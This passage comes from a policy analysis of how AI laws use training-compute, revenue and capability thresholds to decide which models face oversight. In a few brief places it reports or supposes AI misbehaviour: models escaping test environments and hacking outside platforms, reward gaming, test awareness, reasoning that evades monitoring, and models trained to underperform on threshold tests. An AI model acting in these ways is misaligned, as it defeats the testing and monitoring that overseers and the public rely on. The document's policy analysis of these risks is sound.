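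McCandlish did not give totals for individual models or a full accounting method. In the LessWrong thread on the disclosure, backslashN points to a later clarification that the figures include post-training, the stages after the initial training on text. Nesov replies that "most" allows exceptions, and that the Mythos and Fable models probably used more than 10^26 FLOP. If so, Anthropic's most capable models may also be its largest, and the disclosure would be evidence against the 10^26 threshold but would not overturn the ranking of models by compute.

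How compute is counted could also matter. Nesov thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI probably keep training existing models instead of always starting from scratch. Suppose a base model takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP and each of two later versions adds 1.5 × 10^25. The last version then took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP if only its own training is counted, but 1.1 × 10^26 if the earlier training is included. New York's definition includes later fine-tuning, so a regulator there would presumably use the larger number.

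Anthropic has a stake in this debate because it has asked lawmakers for a lower threshold. But by McCandlish's account, a lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most other developers, and publishing the information puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. The claim also fits Anthropic's earlier statement about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, quoted by Willison. The company added that future models would be much bigger, but if 3.7 Sonnet used close to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, later models could use several times as much compute and still fall short of 10^26.

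### Better methods

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute developers need to reach a given capability. Epoch AI cites estimates that this requirement falls 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP could therefore match what once took 10^26 after 3.9 years at the slowest rate, 2.1 years at threefold a year, or 1.4 years at the fastest. Progress may also speed up. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist expects a possible burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

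Such progress outdates any fixed threshold, but it doesn't necessarily change how models released at the same time rank against each other. If every developer learned of the same improvements at the same time, the largest run would still tend to produce the most capable model. Compute becomes a less reliable predictor of that ranking when one developer has methods the others lack, as McCandlish believes Anthropic does.

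Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, to support the thresholds governments have chosen. One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023 that the smallest Llama 3 model outperformed a year later. The 6ND formula gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon's 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens, about five times the Llama model's 7.2 × 10^23. Hooker also points out that better data and further training can greatly improve a model with little extra compute.

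The Falcon example compares models from different years, so it is better evidence that thresholds become outdated than that compute is a poor way to rank models from the same period. Hooker disagrees with Heim and Koessler less than their conclusions suggest. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect measure of risk, and their case depends on evaluations to make up for this. Hooker's objection is most serious where a law imposes duties based on compute alone.

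Some algorithmic improvements help large developers more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many methods do little or even hurt in small training runs and become more useful as compute grows. In an example with invented numbers, a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. If the gain rose steadily between those points, effective compute would grow as C^1.11, where C is training compute. The largest runs would then have a bigger lead in effective compute than in raw compute.

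Commenters on LessWrong disagree about what the disclosure means for international agreements that limit AI by monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN calls it very bad news, because trailing developers with unmonitored chips might soon be able to train dangerous models. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If Claude Fable 5 needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, another developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it.

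### Capability that comes after pretraining

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, used to take nearly all of the model's training compute. Developers now add a lot of capability afterwards through reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this later stage.

The article responds to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss as one of the measures for limiting their progress. Kaplan compares loss with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale, described in Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. The two companies measure loss on different text, so losses are comparable only within a company. 机器之心 gives the following values.

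| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit based on pretraining loss would stop GPT-4.5 before o3. Kaplan also worries that such a limit would push developers to do more reinforcement learning on smaller base models. This might be riskier, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to get high scores in unwanted ways.

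These comparisons are evidence against pretraining loss, which differs from total training compute. The compute OpenAI spent on reinforcement learning for o3 would count towards New York's threshold. A threshold on total compute would therefore reflect some of the difference between GPT-4o and o3, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how much.

Distillation, which means training a student model on the outputs of a more capable teacher model, is harder to account for. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples produced mostly with R1. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, training a 7-billion-parameter student on them once would add 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP to its original training compute. That is about 1/20,000 of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, R1's base model. The students didn't match R1 overall, but they became much better at mathematics than expected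 for their size.

Distillation weakens the link between a model's own compute and its capability, but it also makes the largest models more important. Nesov suggests that some of the recent Opus models may have learned from Mythos. If they did, their capability depends partly on a training run that their own compute totals leave out. Other developers also catch up quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was 6 to 7 months behind the closed models in cyber capabilities, though the finding doesn't show how much distillation contributed to catching up.

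Inference compute, which a model uses while answering, doesn't count as training compute. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that using more of it can make a model below a training-compute threshold as capable as one above it. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token it writes. If it writes 10 million tokens on a hard problem instead of 1,000, the compute for that problem rises from 2 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^18 FLOP, while the model's training compute stays the same.

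Extra inference may improve an answer a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the problem, and it costs money each time. Ord points out that this cost makes a stolen or freely downloaded model less useful to someone who can't afford to run it at full strength. The danger would then depend partly on who has a large supply of chips, which a threshold for individual training runs doesn't measure.

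### Two models on either side of the threshold (author's own calculation)

Suppose one developer trains Model A with 2 × 10^26 FLOP using older methods. Another trains Model B with only 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but uses methods that get six times as much capability out of each FLOP.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Relative efficiency | 1 | 6 |
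| Effective compute | 2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Above the EU's threshold of 10^25 | yes | yes |
| Above California's and New York's threshold of 10^26 | yes | no |

Model B is more capable, but only Model A counts as a frontier model in California and New York. Any efficiency advantage above a factor of 4 would produce this result. At threefold progress a year, a factor of 4 corresponds to methods 15 months newer, or 10 to 28 months newer across the range Epoch AI cites. Such a gap is easy to find between a model from early 2025 and one from late 2026, but it would be a very large lead for one leading company to hold over another at the same time.

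The EU's lower threshold covers both models, so the Commission could evaluate them and find that B is the more capable. A lower threshold covers more models that are capable despite using less compute, but it also covers more that turn out to be harmless, because compute is still an imperfect measure of capability.

Some evidence suggests that the 10^26 FLOP threshold has already left a real incident unregulated. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported in September that SB 53 did not apply to a hacking incident involving OpenAI. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 FLOP alone had left an incident connected with Hugging Face outside regulation. A law can also miss an incident for other reasons, such as a narrow definition of harm, so lowering the threshold might not be enough to cover the next one.

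California published a review of its rules, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November 2026. It followed dozens of incidents in which AI models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The announcement, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists three main proposals:

- The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment.
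- Companies would have to report more incidents and prepare ways to shut their models down, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

As the governor's office summarises them, none of the three proposals depends on training compute. Standards for all AI companies would apply to Model B's developer as well as Model A's. The proposals on shutdown and self-improvement concern what a model does, which is closer to the source of the danger than the amount of compute used to train it.

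### From compute to harm

Even a perfect ranking of models by capability would leave open how much more dangerous the top ones are. Suppose training compute C follows a power law,

P(C > c) = (m/c)^α,

and the expected harm from a model is H = aC^b, where a and b are positive constants. Harm exceeds h exactly when compute exceeds (h/a)^(1/b). Putting this into the power law gives

P(H > h) = (am^b / h)^(α/b).

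Harm therefore also follows a power law, with exponent α/b, so its tail is heavier than that of compute if b is above 1 and lighter if b is below 1.

For a single year's models, the log-uniform distribution is more realistic than a power law. If models are log-uniform over five orders of magnitude, the top order of magnitude contains 20% of them. Its share of the total harm is

(1 − 10^(−b)) / (1 − 10^(−5b)).

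| b | Increase in harm from tenfold compute | Tail exponent of harm if α = 1.5 | Share of harm from the top order of magnitude, if log-uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6-fold | 7.5 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 3.2-fold | 3 | 69% |
| 1 | 10-fold | 1.5 | 90% |
| 2 | 100-fold | 0.75 | 99% |

A regulator who examined only the top fifth of models would cover nearly all the expected harm if b were 2, and less than half of it if b were 0.2. With b at 2 and α at 1.5, average harm would be infinite without an upper limit, even though average compute is finite.

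Harm may also level off, because once a model is capable enough to cause a particular kind of disaster, more capability may add little. If, in the log-uniform example with models from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, harm grew in proportion to compute up to 10^24 FLOP and then stayed constant, the top two orders of magnitude would each account for 41% of the harm. If harm grew only with the logarithm of compute, a power-law distribution of compute would produce an exponential distribution of harm, which isn't heavy-tailed.

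Even with diminishing returns on benchmarks, harm could grow more slowly or more quickly than compute. Denain estimates that a tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 points on the hardest GPQA questions. If harm doubled with every 4 points, that increase would multiply harm by 8, so b, the exponent relating harm to compute, would be 0.9. If harm doubled with every 3 points, it would grow 16-fold and b would be 1.2. Nobody knows how harm rises with benchmark scores, and changing the assumed doubling interval from 4 points to 3 is enough to give harm a heavier tail than compute instead of a lighter one.

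Harm also depends on how many people use a model, what safeguards it has and how well its potential victims can defend themselves. When independent quantities multiply, the one with the heaviest tail determines the tail of the product. If the part of harm due to compute has a tail exponent of 3 and the number of users has a tail exponent of 1.5, which means a heavier tail, the worst harms will mostly come from models with unusually many users, whether or not those models are large.

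Data on the link between model size and dangerous behavior are scarce and mixed. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic audited four recent models for misalignment, meaning behavior that conflicts with the developer's intentions. Scores improved as the base models grew, falling from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of the tests, which may have made it behave better. However, OpenAI found that as pretraining loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

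There is even less evidence on actual harm. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that US adults were no more likely to face cyber incidents than when Claude Fable 5 came out in June. Over the summer, the score of Anthropic's public models on the company's own capability index rose from 169.9 for Fable 5 to 174.6 for Fable 5.1, released in August. Harm from everyday attacks may have levelled off, defences may have kept up, or attackers may need more time. But if harm is heavy-tailed, most of the expected damage comes from rare disasters, and a few months of survey data would probably look the same whether b was 0.5 or 2.

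## Thresholds that move, and thresholds on money

A fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers more models every year and still misses some capable ones, such as most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Lawmakers, researchers and companies have proposed other ways to pick out the models that need oversight. Some proposals would let the compute threshold move, automatically or by official decision. Others would use a developer's finances or tests of what a model can do.

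### Thresholds in standard deviations (author's own calculation)

Regulators could set a moving threshold by covering every model more than a certain number of standard deviations above the average. No AI law does this, but researchers have sorted models this way. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* gives the logarithm of each model's compute a z-score, which is its distance in standard deviations from the mean for models of about the same age. Models from after 2016 with a z-score of at least 0.76 count as "large-scale".

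Sevilla and colleagues first looked at a chart to decide which models stood out, then chose 0.76 as the cutoff because it reproduced their selection, not for any theoretical reason. They acknowledge this and say they aren't confident in the distinction. Their counts of large-scale models range from 16 to 21. This imprecision does little harm in a history of the field, but a law needs a cutoff that also works for future models.

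The share of models that a z-score cutoff covers depends on the distribution's shape. A cutoff 0.76 standard deviations above the mean of the logarithms covers 22% of a lognormal population and 28% of a log-uniform one. A cutoff at two standard deviations covers 2.3% of the lognormal population but none of the log-uniform one, whose largest model is only √3, or about 1.73, standard deviations above the mean.

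The cutoff also depends on which models are on the list. If models are distributed log-uniformly between 10^21 and 10^26 FLOP, the 0.76 cutoff is 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, but it falls to 1.1 × 10^24 if the range extends down to 10^19. Some developers would then face new duties only because someone had added small models to a database.

A threshold in standard deviations has a worse problem on the ordinary scale. Suppose 100 models are spread log-uniformly over five orders of magnitude, up to b, and one new model is added at 4.6 times b, about a year's growth at the frontier.

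| | 100 models | With the new record |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.087b | 0.132b |
| Standard deviation | 0.189b | 0.485b |
| Mean plus two standard deviations | 0.47b | 1.10b |
| Models above that threshold | about 7 | 1 |

The new model accounts for 83% of the sum of squares, so it largely determines the standard deviation. The threshold more than doubles, and the previous record holder, at b, becomes exempt although it has not changed. Any new record more than about 4.1 times the old one has this effect. On the logarithmic scale, the same new model would raise the 0.76 cutoff by only 13%.

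A regulator could avoid the jump by covering a fixed fraction of models, such as the largest tenth. One record can't move that threshold much. But if the list doubled, it would cover twice as many models, even if all the additions were tiny.

### Thresholds tied to the largest model

A frontier-connected threshold depends only on the largest existing model. In an example from Kumar and Manning, a regulator notes the largest model at the start of a three-month period. Any model trained during those months has to meet extra reporting or transparency requirements if it is at least a tenth as large.

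The advantage of a threshold that moves with the largest model is a steady workload for the regulator. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the number of new models above 10^25 FLOP more than doubles. A regulator who wanted fewer could cover only models within half an order of magnitude of the largest, for a median forecast of 6 to 8 a year.

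The count can vary from year to year even when the median forecast is steady. Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals for one order of magnitude run from about 6 models to as many as 35. The actual counts in their data were 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. With the largest model set at GPT-4o's known size, their median for 2024 is 31. The later medians are flat partly because the forecast draws the largest model's share from the same range every year, so high and low counts cancel out over 1,000 runs, whereas a regulator would see only one outcome each year.

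Using Epoch AI's estimates, the threshold would have moved as follows. (Grok 4 would also have raised it in 2025, by about a tenth.)

| From | Largest known model | Threshold one order of magnitude below |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| February 2025 | Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP |

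In late 2026, this threshold is almost the same as California's fixed one, but the frontier-connected threshold will rise with the next record.

Grok-3 alone would have raised the threshold ninefold. Under quarterly updates, a developer who trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in early 2025 would have had to report it. A developer who trained an identical model that spring would not have had to, even though it would pose the same risk of helping someone make a weapon.

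Better training methods make this worse. If the frontier grows 4.6-fold and methods become three times as efficient each year, the effective compute of the largest exempt model rises about 14-fold a year. Frontier-connected thresholds therefore don't suit a risk that begins at a fixed level of capability. They suit risks that come from being ahead, because nobody has experience with a model far larger than any before it, and people defending against it have only weaker models to help them.

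The threshold also depends entirely on one model's compute, which outsiders usually know poorly. If the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is off by up to a factor of 3 in either direction, the right threshold could be anywhere from 3.1 × 10^25 to 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP. At 15 models per order of magnitude, a threefold error would add or remove about 7 models a year. Under a fixed threshold, the same error could misclassify only Astra.

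A regulator could require the leading developer to report its compute, but anyone could then work out that figure by multiplying the published threshold by ten. If the regulator rounded the threshold to the nearest half order of magnitude, outsiders could infer the figure only to within a factor of about 1.8 either way, though the threshold would be slightly off.

Manipulation seems less of a worry. A company could train a huge, wasteful model to raise the threshold and exempt its other models, but doubling GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute would cost about $2.6 billion at $2 per H100-hour. A new record can only raise the threshold, so a model that was exempt when its training started would stay exempt unless the regulator corrected an earlier estimate downwards.

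### Thresholds that officials can revise

The EU and California both let officials revise their thresholds. Article 51(3) of the AI Act allows the European Commission to change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The European Parliament and the EU's member states then have three months to object, which they can extend to six. If frontier compute grows 4.6-fold a year, it would rise by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1 during that period.

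SB 53 gives California's officials less power. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must reassess the law's definitions and recommend whether to update them, but the legislature would have to pass a new law to adopt any changes. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. By early December 2026, neither the EU nor California had used its provision to change a threshold, though the EU's threshold was under review.

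Yearly revision would be frequent enough to control the number of models the threshold covers, if officials carried it out. Suppose they set the threshold one order of magnitude below the frontier, where it covers 15 new models a year. After one year without revision, it would cover about 25 new models a year, and after three years, about 45.

It is harder to say which way the threshold should move. An official should raise it 4.6-fold a year to keep covering the same small group of leading models, but cut it to about a third each year to keep covering the same capabilities as methods improve. After one year, the two thresholds would differ 14-fold.

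As Kumar and Manning note, the EU can move the AI Act's threshold in either direction. The Center for Data Innovation points out that Article 51(3) mentions improvements in algorithms and in hardware efficiency. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware could be a reason to raise it, because it makes large runs cheaper and so brings in more developers.

### How supercomputer export controls moved

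The US government has tried to keep a computing threshold up to date before. During the Cold War and afterwards, exporters needed a licence to sell powerful computers to many countries. In the 1990s, officials measured computers' performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In early 1994, the Clinton administration raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. In October 1995, it announced a system that divided countries into four tiers. The table shows the limits above which sales to countries such as China, India and Russia needed a licence.

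| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, or about 1.7-fold a year on average. But it didn't rise for almost four years, and then officials raised it five times in two and a half years. If a threshold for AI training compute stayed fixed for almost four years, frontier compute growing 4.6-fold a year would increase about 300-fold before the first revision.

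The government based the 1995 limits largely on a study by Stanford University researchers, who looked for a range of computer speeds in which controls could work. The range started at the speed of computers too common for any government to track and ended at the speeds that important military calculations required. The bottom of the range rose as ordinary computers became faster.

In 1998, auditors from the General Accounting Office, which investigates the government for Congress, criticised the lack of analysis of how countries of concern might use faster computers for military purposes. In 2002, they found that the justification for 190,000 MTOPS focused on how widely available such computers were and didn't fully address the risks to national security.

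Officials raised the limits mainly because controls on common machines had stopped working, even though the computers were still just as useful for designing weapons. A similar argument could apply to AI once many open-weight models have a dangerous capability, since duties on one more developer would then achieve little. That argument wouldn't show that the models were safe.

The measure itself also stopped working. In 2000, the auditors called the control system ineffective because a buyer could link many slower, unrestricted computers to get the performance of a restricted one. The government replaced MTOPS with another measure in 2006. Training compute has comparable weaknesses that no schedule for revising the threshold would fix, since distillation and extra inference can make a model more capable than one would expect from its own training compute.

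The comparison with export controls is limited because those controls could block a sale altogether, and a foreign competitor might then win the sale. Most duties in the AI laws require a developer to test, document and report, so a threshold set somewhat too low harms AI developers less than it harmed computer makers.

### Revenue and spending

Lawmakers can also spare small developers by setting thresholds on revenue. California's SB 53 covers every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but reserves its strictest rules for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That figure includes affiliates' revenue, so a large company can't avoid these stricter rules by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

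New York's RAISE Act originally set a minimum compute cost of $100 million for covered models, and it also covered models distilled from larger ones. The March 2026 amendments replaced both provisions with California's wording.

A minimum cost implies a compute threshold. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% of peak speed, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. If chip speed per dollar rises 1.3-fold a year, the same sum buys 10^26 FLOP after about 15 months. The implied compute threshold would rise automatically, but the ratio of frontier compute to that threshold would still grow 3.5-fold a year.

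In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed combining compute with money. Its rules would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also meets at least one of two financial tests:

- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation;
- it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. The spending test is meant to cover developers that have raised a lot of money but don't sell much yet. The proposal is also narrower than California's rule in one respect, because it counts only revenue from AI. A supermarket chain with $10 billion in sales that trained one very large model would count as a large developer in California, but under Anthropic's proposal it would count only if it met one of the AI-specific tests.

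This proposal relies heavily on money to separate developers. A training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million at the same rental price, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

### Is revenue heavy-tailed too?

Revenue, like compute, is heavy-tailed. Company sizes are a standard example of a power law, and the economist Robert Axtell estimated an α of about 1.06 for American firms in 1997, measured by number of employees. If revenue follows the same law from $500,000 to a maximum of $500 billion, about one firm in 1,500 has revenue above $500 million, and those firms take in about 40% of all revenue (author's own calculation).

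This helps a regulator, because a single threshold can exempt nearly all firms and still cover a large share of the industry. An audited revenue figure is also far more accurate than an outsider's estimate of training compute, which may be off by a factor of 3 or more.

But a heavy tail has no natural gap for a threshold. With an α of 1.06, slightly more firms earn between $250 million and $500 million than earn more than $500 million, so halving the threshold would roughly double the number of firms above it. The distribution also shifts. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and a start-up with $50 million in revenue that triples every year passes $500 million in about two years. Adjusting the threshold for inflation would hardly delay that.

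Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. Renting the chips for a run as large as Grok-3's would cost about $650 million. A developer with few customers could pay for that and spend another $350 million on other research before reaching Anthropic's spending threshold. Such a case would be unusual, because leading developers spend far more on experiments than on any single run. But the financial tests would exempt that developer however capable its model was.

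### The dispute over 10^25

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has objected to Anthropic's lower compute threshold. A draft bill based on the company's proposal reached the press in October. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

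Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, again asked Congress for federal rules. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals had been received coldly outside the company. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks argues that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, so rules meant for the most advanced systems would also reach less capable ones. Large laboratories would gain an advantage, he says, because they could absorb the costs more easily than small firms and independent developers.

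The arithmetic is right for the largest known model, GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI estimates at 94 times the proposed threshold, but not for every frontier model. Anthropic says some of its 2026 models pushed the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, so those models are within a factor of ten of 10^25.

The concern about fixed costs is reasonable too. Anthropic's framework would require a safety framework, a risk report at least every six months, an independent evaluator and a security programme. If these cost $10 million a year in total, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 2% of it on them, while a company with $50 million would spend 20%.

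The financial tests are the best answer to that concern. Under the framework, a company with $50 million in revenue and $100 million in research spending would be exempt, whatever the size of its models. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described the draft bill as a translation of the framework into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If the bill keeps both financial tests, it wouldn't cover most start-ups.

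Sacks is still partly right to say "eventually". Compute gets cheaper and successful start-ups grow, so more companies would cross all the thresholds each year unless the agency raised them. But by then those companies would be earning or spending hundreds of millions of dollars, which would weaken the argument that they can't afford a compliance team.

Anthropic came closest to replying directly on 4 December, in the post where Sam McCandlish disclosed the compute figures. According to IT之家, McCandlish explained that Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended 10^25 since June. McCandlish also said the lower threshold could affect Anthropic more than most other developers, which partly answers the suspicion that the company wants to burden its competitors. But a smaller company could still find the cost harder to bear, even if the rule covered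 more of Anthropic's models.

Others think the bill asks too little. Mowshowitz criticises the burden of proof that the government would have to meet before a court could block a dangerous model. Cimino replied that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but that the standard can't be so high that the government never uses that power. Changing the compute threshold would not resolve this disagreement, which is about what happens to a model once it is covered.

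### Defining the frontier by capability

In August 2026, the Center for Data Innovation proposed that laws stop using training compute to define frontier models. It wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to define them by capabilities relevant to the risks the laws address. The body would consult the private sector and update the definition regularly.

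The proposal addresses a real weakness, which is that models with the same capabilities can fall under different rules. A developer can distil or quantize a large model, prune it by removing parameters that contribute little, or use sparse upcycling to turn a dense model into a mixture-of-experts model instead of training one from scratch. Each method can preserve much of the original model's capability with a fraction of its training compute. A capability test would treat these models alike, and it would also cover an efficient model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP.

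The biggest drawback of a threshold based on test results is timing. A developer can calculate training compute before a run begins, but can test a model only once a version of it exists. Duties that should apply during training, such as protecting the model from theft, would need some other trigger.

A regulator would also have to decide which models to test. Developers have uploaded millions to Hugging Face, too many to run weapons evaluations on them all. Compute is an obvious first filter, so regulators would probably end up using it again. Anthropic's proposed framework also starts with compute and money, and Anthropic suggests adding a capability threshold later if dangerous models come to need less compute.

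Tests also have errors. If a model answers half of a 200-question test correctly, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. That corresponds to a factor of two in compute, based on Denain's results on GPQA (author's own calculation). Longer or repeated tests would reduce this error, but not the larger uncertainty about whether the questions measure the danger.

The result also depends on how hard the testers try. More inference compute, better tools or extra training can raise a model's score. A developer who wants to stay below a legal threshold has a reason to try less hard, or to train the model to do badly on that test. An independent evaluator could make this harder, but would need enough access and computing power to do its own testing.

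A definition based on capability still has to be either fixed or relative. The AI Act's standard rises as the most advanced models improve. The Center for Data Innovation also wants the category to stay focused on a relatively small number of models. If 80 models could help someone build a biological weapon, a fixed definition based on that capability would include all 80, while one that kept the group small would exempt most of them.
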